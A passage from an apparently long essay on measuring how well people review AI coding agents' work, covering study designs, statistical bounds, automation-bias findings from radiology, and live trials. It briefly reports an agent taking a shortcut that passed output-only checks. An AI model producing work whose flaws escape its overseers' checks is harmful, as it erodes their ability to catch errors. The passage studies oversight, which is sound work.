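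A split-plot design divides the reviewers and cases into G groups, and each group of reviewers judges only its own block of cases. If every reviewer still judges the block in both arms, the variance of the difference is:

V_R/J + V_C/N + G × V_RC/(JN)

Splitting leaves the first two terms alone and increases only the last. In the design with 30 reviewers and 80 faulty changes, the last term is about 15% of the variance, so having everyone read everything reduces a term that is already small. Here is that design beside a split-plot one with eight groups, each with five reviewers and 20 faulty changes:

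| | Fully crossed | Split-plot |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 30 | 40 |
| Faulty changes | 80 | 160 |
| Faulty changes per reviewer | 80 | 20 |
| Hours per reviewer | 53 | 13 |
| Total hours | 1,600 | 533 |
| Standard error (points) | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The split-plot study saves 1,067 hours of review but needs 80 more planted errors. At $100 an hour, it is cheaper as long as each extra error costs less than about $1,300 to prepare and check. If a long agent record takes an hour to review instead of 20 minutes, the break-even cost rises to about $4,000 per error. Split-plot designs therefore suit long records, unless planting errors in those records also takes proportionally more work.

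Evidence from radiology supports this. *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018) proved that a split-plot design can match the power of a fully crossed one with fewer readings if it uses more cases with a known answer. *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs* (Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis, 2012) found that three methods of analysis gave sound results for split-plot studies. In one comparison, a fully crossed design with six readers and 120 patients required 1,440 readings. Splitting it into two blocks halved that number and reduced statistical efficiency by only 14%.

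In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could stand in for people at telling a line from a pair of dots in simulated brain scans. From a pilot with three readers and 50 pairs of images, they calculated that they needed four readers and 640 pairs. They divided all the pairs among the readers with no overlap, so each reader judged 160 pairs under four imaging conditions. The images were computer-generated, so new pairs took little effort to make and there was no reason to have two people read the same one.

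Engineers may remember a long change too well to judge it in both arms. They could instead judge twice as many changes once each, as in the earlier allocation. That takes the same number of hours and gives, at best, about the same precision.

### Showing that a new arrangement is not much worse

Sometimes the aim is to save time without losing much protection. Suppose that having reviewers read a summary instead of the agent's full record would save a company ten minutes per change. Over 1,000 changes, that is 167 hours, or $16,700, enough to offset the losses from a drop of about 8 points in the catch rate. The company could then set a *non-inferiority margin* of 8 points and adopt the summary only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in the catch rate lies above −8 points. Alonzo (2023) similarly explains in *Sample Size Considerations*, slides from a radiology workshop,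 that a cheaper or quicker test may be allowed a margin, such as 0.05.

If the two arrangements are truly equal, the study has to be as large as one designed to detect an 8-point difference. With the same variance components as before, 40 reviewers and 160 faulty changes would be enough, even after splitting them into four groups to save three-quarters of the reviewing. Assuming that the new arrangement is better reduces the sample the study appears to need. In an example from Hillis and Schartz, a margin of 0.03 in AUC with an expected improvement of 0.02 needs the same sample as detecting a difference of 0.05. Without the expected improvement, the study could tolerate only about a third as much variance.

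Failing to find a difference in a small study is weak evidence that none exists. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Even if all 48 judgements were independent, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 28 percentage points either side of zero, so the new interface could be far worse than the old one.

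The margin also needs a better justification than convenience, and wide variation among reviewers is not a reason to accept a lower average catch rate. Yu and colleagues counted their software as similar to human readers if the share of correct answers differed by less than 0.1, partly because other studies had found large differences between individual readers. In one of the four conditions, the software's share was 0.065 higher, with an interval of 0.034 to 0.095, which met the criterion even though the interval excludes zero. A margin this wide may still be reasonable for a proof of concept.

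A badly chosen set of errors makes non-inferiority easier to show. If reviewers catch all the planted errors or none of them, the two arms will look the same whatever effect the interface has. The set should contain errors that reviewers sometimes catch with the old arrangement.

### Bounding a rare miss

If reviewers catch every planted error, their miss rate may be low, but it isn't necessarily zero. If the true rate were *p*, the probability of no misses in 60 independent judgements would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 5%. Dividing three by the number of judgements gives approximately the same bound.

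Judgements by the same person are not independent. If each of ten reviewers judges six errors and the correlation between one reviewer's judgements is 0.2, the 60 judgements give about as much information as 60/(1 + 5 × 0.2) = 30 independent ones. If the reviewers miss none of the errors, the upper bound on the miss rate then rises to about 10%. A study with no misses has no variation from which to estimate the correlation, so researchers have to take it from earlier studies and try several values.

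This calculation assumes 60 different errors. If all ten people judge the same six errors, different people's judgements of the same error will also be correlated. If this second correlation is also 0.2, the 60 judgements are equivalent to about 16 independent ones, and the bound is about 17%.

Demonstrating a very low miss rate takes a large study. To put an upper bound of 1% on the rate, a team needs about 300 independent judgements without a single miss. If each reviewer judges six errors, and judgements by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.2, the study needs about 100 reviewers and 600 different errors.

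### What eight experts can establish

Many teams will never find 40 qualified reviewers, let alone 100. With eight experts, 40 faulty changes and the usual components, a study can reliably detect only gains of about 18 points or more. Unlimited cases would lower that minimum to about 12. Such a team can't claim that a checker adds 5 or 10 points for experts in general, and a non-significant result doesn't show that the checker is useless.

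If the eight reviewers are the only people who approve the agent's changes, the team can treat them as fixed. The smallest detectable gain then falls to about 13 points with 40 faulty changes, and to between 6 and 7 points with 160. But the result covers only these eight reviewers, so it stops applying as they leave.

Eight readers are also enough for a pilot. *QICOM* (2026), which describes software for evaluating image quality, refers to a feasibility protocol with eight readers, 24 cases and four hidden repeats to measure how consistently a reader judges the same case. It treats these as planning numbers and calls for a pilot before calculating the size of a confirmatory study.

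A small group can produce much stronger evidence of a weakness than of safety. If all eight experts miss an error, the team can be 95% confident that at least 69% of similar experts would miss it too, but if all eight catch it, up to 31% might still miss it. Even if each expert catches five out of five errors, and all 40 errors are different, the upper bound on the general miss rate is still about 13%, assuming the same correlation of 0.2. The 69% bound applies only to an error the team chose in advance. If the team picks out the worst of 40 errors afterward, or a red team's most successful ones, it needs to retest them on new people before applying the bound.

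## Finding the misses that the agent caused

An error that all eight experts miss is hard to catch, but the agent may not have caused the misses. An *automation-induced miss* is an error that a reviewer would have caught without the agent's output but missed with it. Researchers can't observe both outcomes in a single reading, so they have to use other readings of the same case to estimate whether the reviewer would have caught the error without the output.

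The agent's output can cause a miss in two ways. A checker that raises no warning about a faulty line can lead the reviewer to skip the line, which researchers call an error of *omission*. The reviewer can also believe a false statement in a summary, such as that refunds are subtracted, which is an error of *commission*. Both are forms of automation bias. They need separate measurements, because a set of cases in which the agent only makes false claims can't show how missing warnings affect reviewers.

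### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The British experiment with 50 readers found no significant average effect of computer-aided detection (CAD), but the software had failed to mark the cancer in only about 16 of the 180 cases. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a new set of 60 cases with many more such failures. Of the 30 cases with cancer, the software had marked the cancer in 10, marked only other places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. The researchers kept the set similar to the earlier ones in other ways so that readers wouldn't notice how much more often the software failed.

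Twenty readers from the earlier experiment judged the new set with CAD. They caught only 52% of the cancers, which could have meant that the software misled them or that the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without CAD:

| | With CAD (20 readers) | Without CAD (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
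| Cancers with only other places marked (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with nothing marked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers (30) | 52% | 68% |
| Healthy women correctly not recalled (30) | 90% | 86% |

Both explanations were partly right. Even without CAD, readers caught fewer cancers than the usual 80% or so. Six experienced readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded from their comments that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. When those six are excluded, a smaller gap remains. Readers caught 61% of the remaining cancers with CAD and 73% without it. Among those where CAD had marked nothing, they caught 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

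The main weakness is that the researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. This could matter, because the readers with CAD caught 9 points fewer of the correctly marked cancers (first row of the table), and a correct mark shouldn't make anyone miss a cancer. That difference was not statistically significant, but if it reflects a general difference between the groups, we should subtract it from the other rows. The loss then shrinks from 25 points to 16 for cancers with nothing marked, and from 13 to 4 for those with only other places marked. On the other hand, 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without, so the CAD group had better formal qualifications.

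Readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women whose films had no marks (6%, against 12% without CAD), so they had become less willing to recall anyone whose film the software had not marked. The rough conversion used earlier for Fenton's data gives an AUC for unmarked films of 0.70 with CAD and 0.78 without it, which suggests that readers also became somewhat worse at telling who had cancer. The difference in AUC is very uncertain because there were only nine unmarked cancers.

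Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways that a lack of marks could cause misses. Readers may search an unmarked film less thoroughly, or they may notice something ambiguous and decide that it can't matter because the software didn't mark it. The researchers had told everyone to look at the films before the marks, so the second explanation would mean that readers were using CAD to rule findings out, as some of Lehman's radiologists may also have done.

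A 2026 experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham adds some evidence from eye tracking. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median catch rate fell from 71% to 39%. Their eye movements barely changed, going from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second and from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds per fixation. Such small changes fit the second account better, although averages over a whole image can't show whether a reader's eyes ever reached the cancer. The unaided reading always came first, and with the AI, readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women it had wrongly marked, so specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%. Part of the fall in the catch rate may therefore reflect a general reluctance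 to recall in the second round.

Reviewers are sometimes right to pay less attention to changes that a checker leaves unmarked. Suppose a checker marks 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, and 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty. Only four of the 886 unmarked changes are then faulty. Reviewers who catch 70% of faulty changes on their own would catch 14. If, with the checker, they catch 90% of the marked faulty changes but only 40% of the unmarked ones, they catch 16, so the checker is worth having even though it causes some misses.

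The readers in Alberdi's study had learned to trust the absence of a mark in an earlier experiment, when the software missed fewer cancers. Each set of 60 cases in that experiment contained one or two unmarked cancers among 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases, whereas the new set contained nine among 18. Ten of the 20 readers later answered a questionnaire about the new set. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful. The size of the effect therefore applies when a tool gets much worse without anyone noticing. A checker could face this situation when a company switches to a new coding agent that makes different mistakes.

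### Decisions aided and decisions hindered

An average effect near zero can mean that people ignored the machine, or that it helped in some places and hurt in others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, went back to the 50-reader experiment to find out which. Every reader had judged every cancer with and without CAD, so each pair of judgements falls into one of four groups. The reader caught the cancer both times, missed it both times, caught it only with CAD (an *aided* decision) or caught it only without CAD (a *hindered* decision). Cancers caught both times count equally towards both catch rates and cancel out, which leaves:

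change in catch rate = P(aided) − P(hindered)

The researchers then asked how this difference varied with the difficulty of the cancer and the skill of the reader. They measured difficulty as the share of readers who missed the cancer without CAD, and skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, also without CAD. A regression gave them a map of CAD's estimated effect for every combination of the two. On that map, CAD seemed to help ordinary readers with easy cancers and to hurt the best readers on hard ones:

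| | Change in catch rate with CAD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled readers, 45 easier cancers | +0.016 | 0.003 to 0.028 |
| 6 most skilled readers, 15 harder cancers | −0.145 | −0.257 to −0.034 |

The gain amounts to about 32 extra catches in nearly 2,000 pairs of judgements, and the loss to about 13 in 89.

Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They chose the dividing lines after seeing the map, and the confidence intervals don't account for that choice. Different lines would have produced different numbers. The two rows also leave out the best readers' results on easy cancers and the other readers' results on hard ones.

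Choosing the best readers by their unaided scores is also a problem because some of them will have been lucky and will do worse on any second reading. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, since skill was not significantly correlated with unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08), but that is weak reassurance. Without CAD, the six best readers caught 40% of the harder cancers and the other 44 caught 29%. If that 11-point advantage had been pure luck, it would have disappeared on the second reading with or without CAD, and its disappearance would account for most of the 14.5-point loss.

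The pattern also fits automation bias less well than it first appears to. If missing and misplaced marks had misled the best readers, the loss should be concentrated in cancers that CAD failed to mark. But the researchers found no significant effect on these readers when they analyzed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately, and the largest loss in any of their regressions was for correctly marked cancers. The result justifies looking for harm to skilled reviewers in the next study, but it isn't yet strong enough to conclude that the harm is real.

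The next study can avoid most of these problems by ranking reviewers and errors on separate data. The researchers can use a short practice set to measure each reviewer's skill and the pilot to measure how hard each error is to catch. They can then write down the groups before anyone sees a case from the main study.

### How often people disagree with themselves

Some decisions labelled "hindered" differ only by chance, since people who judge the same case twice often give different answers. In the 50-reader experiment, about 28% of recall decisions differed between the reading with CAD and the reading without it. Alberdi and colleagues could not rule out that these differences were random, because no reader had judged the same films twice without CAD.

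Suppose 20 reviewers each judge 20 planted errors with and without an agent's output, which gives 400 pairs of judgements. The reviewers also judge the same errors a second time without the output:

| | Without the agent, then with it | Two readings without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Caught only in the first | 70 | 40 |
| Caught only in the second | 50 | 40 |
| Net change | −20 (−5 points) | 0 |

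The agent's output is associated with a net loss of 20 catches, or 5 percentage points. Of the 70 misses, 40 would be expected from inconsistency alone. Only the excess over 40 in each direction suggests an effect of the agent, so there are about 30 extra hindered decisions and 10 extra aided ones. There is no way to tell which of the 70 misses are the 30 extra ones. The net loss doesn't need this correction, because the repeat readings differ equally in both directions, but it needs a margin of error. Even if all 400 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly no loss to a loss of 10 points.

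The excesses are only approximate. If a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching the error unaided and a 60% chance with the output, then in 100 pairs she will catch, on average, 32 errors only without the output (100 × 0.8 × 0.4) and 12 only with it (100 × 0.2 × 0.6). Two unaided readings would differ in 16 pairs in each direction. The excess of hindered decisions is therefore 16 (32 − 16), although the true loss is 20. The other four appear as a shortfall in aided decisions (16 − 12), so an aided count below the repeat-reading baseline is also a sign of harm.

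Repeat readings fail if people remember the cases. Engineers who repeat their earlier verdict make the baseline look smaller than it is and the agent's effect larger. For distinctive cases, it is better to show each error to one group with the agent's output and to another group without it, then compare how often each group catches it. Inconsistency then adds noise to both rates equally. However, researchers can no longer count how many individual reviewers' decisions the output aided or hindered. They can only count the errors that people catch less often with the output.

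### When the machine says something false

A clean way to test the effect of false claims is to have people judge the same items with and without them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), volunteers classified simulated tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. One group also saw recommendations from a fictitious AI, which were always wrong for one kind of sample. In a later experiment of this kind, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who knew that the AI could err misclassified 32% of the samples on which it was wrong, compared with 4% for people working alone. On the mirror-image samples, where the AI was right, the error rates were 5% with its advice and 13% without.

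The best-known experiment in radiology is harder to interpret. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the standard BI-RADS categories, which express how suspicious an image is. An AI system, in reality a simulation, suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

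| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the 60-point drop in the first row may come from harder images rather than wrong advice. The abstract describes the wrong suggestions as attached to 12 of the 40 mammograms, which implies that correct and wrong advice fell on different images. If those 12 were harder to classify, readers would have been less accurate on them even without advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) credits the study with strong internal validity because it compared each reader with herself. That comparison removes differences between readers but not between images.

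The study also had no arm without AI, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, so some of the gap must be the benefit of correct advice. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist would have been right 55% of the time on her own, correct advice would have added 25 points and wrong advice would have taken away 35.

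The direction of the mistakes is more convincing evidence. When the system suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more often than the other two groups did. Harder images alone would cause more mistakes, but there is no obvious reason those mistakes would match the system's suggestion. So wrong advice almost certainly did some harm in this experiment, though we can't tell how much from its results.

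The same problem appears in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (2020). Pathologists classified 76% of difficult cases correctly without help, and 31% with help when the model was wrong. The 76% covers all the difficult cases, but the 31% covers only those the model got wrong, which were probably harder for the pathologists too. A fair comparison would set the 31% against the pathologists' unaided accuracy on those same cases.

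When a reader gives the same wrong answer as the AI, that doesn't prove the AI influenced the reader. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted a response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, but some of those trainees might have given the same answer on their own.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, handled this better. In a crossover design, nine radiologists judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, and half of the scans contained a false mark. For each artery with a false mark, we can see how the same readers rated it when the mark was absent. This is how often they chose "certainly not present":

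| Radiologists (3 in each group) | Without AI | With a false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced readers had some doubt about 11 of the 30 without AI and 23 with it, so the false marks account for about 12 of the 23 doubtful ratings. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with AI, compared with 9 without it. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it, which is a good reason to record what reviewers believe as well as what they do.

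Experience seems to have protected readers here, but each row covers only three people. The AI was useful overall, raising the share of aneurysms found across all nine readers from 88% to 97% while specificity stayed at 79%. Its false marks caused false alarms, not misses. Because the researchers picked scans for what the AI had marked, we can learn little from the results about aneurysms that it overlooks. Many of the readers assumed it would overlook very few.

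### Reviewing somebody else's first opinion

In the experiments so far, the machine commented on a case it had not produced. Reviewing an agent's finished work is more like being the second reader of a mammogram, who sees the first reader's decision and can accept or change it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, randomly varied whether the first reader was an AI or one of five radiologists and, separately, whether the second reader knew which it was. Four radiologists each reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, and the researchers counted each breast as a case.

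When the first opinion was wrong, reviewers overturned it more readily if it came from the AI. With the correctness of the first opinion held constant, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI went first. Most of this difference came from false alarms, so it may not contradict the studies of automation bias. Over the whole study, the reviewers reversed 193 of 394 false alarms but caught only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. They also dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, and the AI was the first reader in all 13 cases. Greater suspicion of the AI therefore led reviewers to reject some of its correct findings as well as its errors. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

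An AI's mistakes may simply be easier to recognise, so the doubled odds don't show that people treat identical mistakes differently. Its false alarms included harmless large calcium deposits, which reviewers rejected 63% of the time, and harmless masses, which they rejected only 21% of the time. The random disclosure is better evidence about attitudes because it changes what reviewers know without changing what they see. Telling them that the first reader was an AI raised the share of readings they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

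Sossavi and colleagues had no arm in which the second reader worked without a first opinion. Both readers missed the cancer in 32 readings, and we can't know how many of those the second reader would have caught alone. In evaluating an agent, the most important misses are those a person would have caught without the agent's opinion.

*Confirmation bias* reports an experiment that did collect judgements before people saw the machine's answer. Its 192 online participants each faced four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, then gave new probabilities. They knew the model was usually, but not always, right. When asked directly, the model correctly answered three of each person's four questions.

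People moved towards the model's answer whether or not it was correct. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always copied the model. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This half did better than the other on the questions where the model was wrong, though not significantly better overall.

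In 72 conversations, the participant ended up with the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. But in 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it, so the participant was following the model rather than resisting it. A study can avoid this problem by recording one output and showing it to everyone. The participants also began barely above chance, so they had few correct judgements for the model to overturn. A study of engineers, who would catch many errors unaided, could find far more misses caused by the agent.

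### Substitutes for a version without the agent

When people review an agent's own work, there is no version without the agent to compare it with. Having other engineers write the change by hand doesn't show whether something in the agent's output put the reviewer off the scent. There are four partial substitutes:

| Substitute | What it isolates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the agent's summary | The effect of the agent's own account of the work | The effect of work that looks finished and plausible |
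| Label the same work as a person's | The effect of believing that an agent did it | The effect of anything the work or summary contains |
| Require a judgement first | How the output changes a view already formed | The effect on people who start with the output |
| Swap right and wrong versions | The effect of a false claim compared with a true one | Whether either is better than no claim |

Hiding the summary is probably the most useful for everyday review, because reviewers often read the summary first and sometimes read little else. Experimenters can also use it to separate silence from false claims. Suppose different groups of reviewers see the same billing change, which ignores refunds, with different summaries:

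| Agent's summary | Reviewers who catch the error |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Describes the change without mentioning refunds | 50% |
| States that refunds are subtracted | 35% |
| States that refunds are not handled yet | 95% |

Silence causes a 10-point drop here, and the false claim causes a 25-point drop. If the summary comes with an explanation or a list of evidence, the study needs a separate arm to test that, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports this effect in a study that showed radiologists heat maps of what the AI had attended to.

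An experiment that only swapped right and wrong versions would compare the last two rows of the table and find a difference of 60 points, but more than half of that difference is the benefit of a correct summary. Sánchez describes a trial with this limitation, in which researchers randomly gave 44 physicians either a language model's ordinary suggestions or a set with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Swapping solves the problem in Dratsch's experiment, because every case appears with both kinds of advice and its difficulty cancels out. Adding a group with no advice would show how much of the difference is harm from the wrong advice.

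Changing the label tests only whether people defer to machines because they are machines. The evidence is mixed. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Sossavi's reviewers, however, corrected the AI more often when they knew it was an AI. Even if the label makes no difference, the agent may still be causing misses, since a false summary can mislead people whoever they think wrote it. Experimenters also have to remove clues to the source, such as an agent's typical comments, and tell participants afterwards that they were deceived.

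Asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the agent's work shows when each of them changes their mind. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback (9.6 among students). A reviewer of an agent's code could read the task, write down which risks she would check and what total she expects for a test invoice, and then open the agent's work. If she planned to check refunds but didn't after reading in the agent's summary that they were handled, the summary is a likely cause. But writing the list may itself make her more careful than usual, so this method is better for explaining misses than for estimating how common they are.

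### Why confidence ratings and activity logs are not enough

Automation-induced misses are hard to identify from the records organisations already have of how reviewers behave, although using those would be much cheaper. The records describe only what happened with the agent's output present. Suppose two engineers each spend six minutes on the billing change, open the same files and approve it. One doesn't know how refunds work and would have missed the error anyway. The other was about to test a refund but stopped when she read that the agent had already done so. The agent caused only the second miss, but the two engineers' logs are identical.

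Review time is particularly easy to misread, because a drop after an AI tool is introduced doesn't necessarily mean that people have stopped paying attention. In Kim and colleagues' study, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI, and the readers found more aneurysms.

Conversely, a long, busy log can make a review look more effective than it was. In the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online and recording their screens. The research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, and they ended up right 73% to 74% of the time, about the same as the model's 75%. Confidence was also a poor guide in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where most people who missed a defect were sure of their work.

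Logs are much more useful once an experiment has shown that the agent's output causes misses. If reviewers who see the false summary run a refund test half as often as reviewers who see no summary, the summary is leading reviewers to skip the test, and requiring the test might help. If both groups run it equally often but the first group explains away the result, requiring it would change little.

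## Applying the result to live use

Reviewers in a study expect errors, have time to look for them and know that someone is scoring their answers. In live use, errors are rarer, the queue is longer and most decisions go unchecked. Reviewers also come to trust an agent that is nearly always right, and a new version of the agent may replace the one that was studied.

### When errors become rare

Take reviewers who catch 80% of faulty changes and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 changes, they would produce these results:

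| | Half the changes faulty | One in 100 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 400 | 8 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 2 |
| Sound changes flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 7% |
| Share of passed changes that are faulty | 18% | 0.2% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both columns. But when one change in 100 is faulty, only about one in 13 of the flags an engineer investigates will turn out to be a real error, and colleagues will probably press the reviewers to flag less.

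Giving in to that pressure could mean missing more errors. If suspicion scores follow the bell curves used earlier to check Fenton's data, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would lower the catch rate from 80% to 53%. Per 1,000 changes, managers would see false alarms fall from 99 to 20 and the share of flags that are right rise from 7% to 21%, but they wouldn't see missed errors rise from two to nearly five. A live false-alarm rate far below the study's may therefore mean that the catch rate has fallen too.

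### The laboratory and the clinic

Reviewers may also work differently when their decisions have consequences. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists rated mammograms that they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. Gur's team then compared these ratings with the original clinical decisions about the same women. On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (p < 0.01). One possible reason is that readers in a study know their answers won't affect any patient, which the FDA lists as a source of bias.

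Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found more agreement between the clinic and the laboratory. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread about 200 examinations that they had reported in the previous five years. When earlier images were available, agreement with their clinical decisions was 0.72 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Five other readers read one set twice in the laboratory, and agreement between their two readings was 0.77, so moving from clinic to laboratory added little to readers' ordinary inconsistency. Accuracy tended to be higher in the laboratory than in the clinic, the opposite of Gur's result. Soh and colleagues suggest that readers in earlier studies had help in the clinic that they lacked in the laboratory, such as computer-aided detection or extra images.

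I think much of the apparent improvement in the Australian test could come from how the researchers chose the cases. They aimed to fill each set with ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that she had missed, so her clinical catch rate for those cancers was about 50%. If all the cancers were equally hard and she normally caught 70%, she would catch about 70% on rereading without trying any harder.

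Neither study justifies lowering laboratory results by a standard amount. A catch rate from a study of agent review could overstate or understate the rate in live work, and the only way to find out is to measure the live rate.

### How people oversee agents at work

A typical reader study tests one review of finished work, but people who use agents also try to prevent errors earlier. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. The developers restricted what agents could do, planned tasks with them, occasionally watched them work, and reviewed the results. Most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it worked. If careful planning prevents the obvious mistakes, the errors that reach the final review will be harder to catch than a random sample of the agent's mistakes.

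The interviews also revealed four shortcuts in the final review. Developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, accepted passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed the changes, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. Another developer, working on a larger system, read and approved every line. Researchers who instruct every participant to review thoroughly would not see this difference.

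A developer also has to check all the code again after asking for a correction, because the agent may have changed other parts of it. Experimenters could test how well reviewers do this by planting an error in the revised version, away from the requested correction. If reviewers catch 70% of errors in first versions but only 30% of those planted in revisions, the 70% figure is too optimistic for work that goes through several rounds.

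The interviews can't show how common these habits are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers also mostly gave agents small tasks, which may explain why they saw little need to watch them.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes an error that would pass a check of the final answer. Researchers in a computational biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the flies. That fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers found the error only when they examined the agent's steps. A live audit that checks only outputs would record this work as sound,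 although the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with another group of flies.

Examining the agents' steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The report recommends that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. It also argues that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. That is plausible, but the fieldwork did not measure it.

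An organisation can start by comparing review times in the study and in practice. If reviewers spent 20 minutes on each change in the study but spend four in practice, repeating part of the study with a four-minute limit would show how much protection their review still provides.

### A silent trial

Before putting a new checker into use, the organisation can run it on live work and record its output but keep it hidden from everyone. This silent trial shows whether the study represented live work fairly, but not how people will respond to the warnings.

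Suppose the checker marked 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones in the study. If one in 100 live changes is faulty, it should mark about 214 of the next 2,000. If it marks 400 instead, its false-warning rate is probably nearer 20%, and the reviewers in the study saw too few false warnings to represent live use. Auditing a random sample of both marked and unmarked changes would also show whether the checker misses more errors than expected.

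A new agent can also have a silent trial, in which it does the same tasks as the current agent or a person, but in a copy of the system where its actions have no effect. Auditors then count its errors and compare them with those in the study. If the new agent makes a kind of error that the study didn't include, reviewers' ability to catch it is unknown.

### A randomised field trial

The next step is to randomly assign live work to review with or without the checker. The FDA calls this kind of field test an evaluation under actual clinical conditions, but notes that it may be impractical when disease is very rare. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, needed about 106,000 women.

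When errors are rare, trials of agents also need to be very large. To detect an increase in the catch rate from 70% to 80% with 80% power, a trial needs about 290 faulty changes per arm, even if all the judgements are independent. If one change in 100 is faulty, the trial needs nearly 59,000 changes across both arms, and somebody would have to audit the accepted ones to find the misses. Planting the same kinds of errors in both arms greatly reduces the number of changes needed. Researchers can then use ordinary work to measure outcomes that don't depend on rare errors, such as review time, false alarms and delays.

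Randomising individual changes balances the arms well, but a reviewer who sees no warning may not know whether the checker found nothing or was switched off, so the screen has to show which. Even then, habits she forms with the checker may affect how she reviews without it. Randomising whole teams avoids most of this carry-over but requires many teams, since a few unusual ones could otherwise determine the result. A compromise is to switch the checker on and off for each reviewer in blocks of several weeks, in a random order, and exclude the first few days of each block from the analysis.

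The trial should last long enough for trust to develop. If in the first month reviewers catch 65% of the planted errors that the checker leaves unmarked, but only 45% in the third, a three-month average would hide the decline. A comparison group of reviewers working without the checker would show whether the decline has another cause, such as workload.

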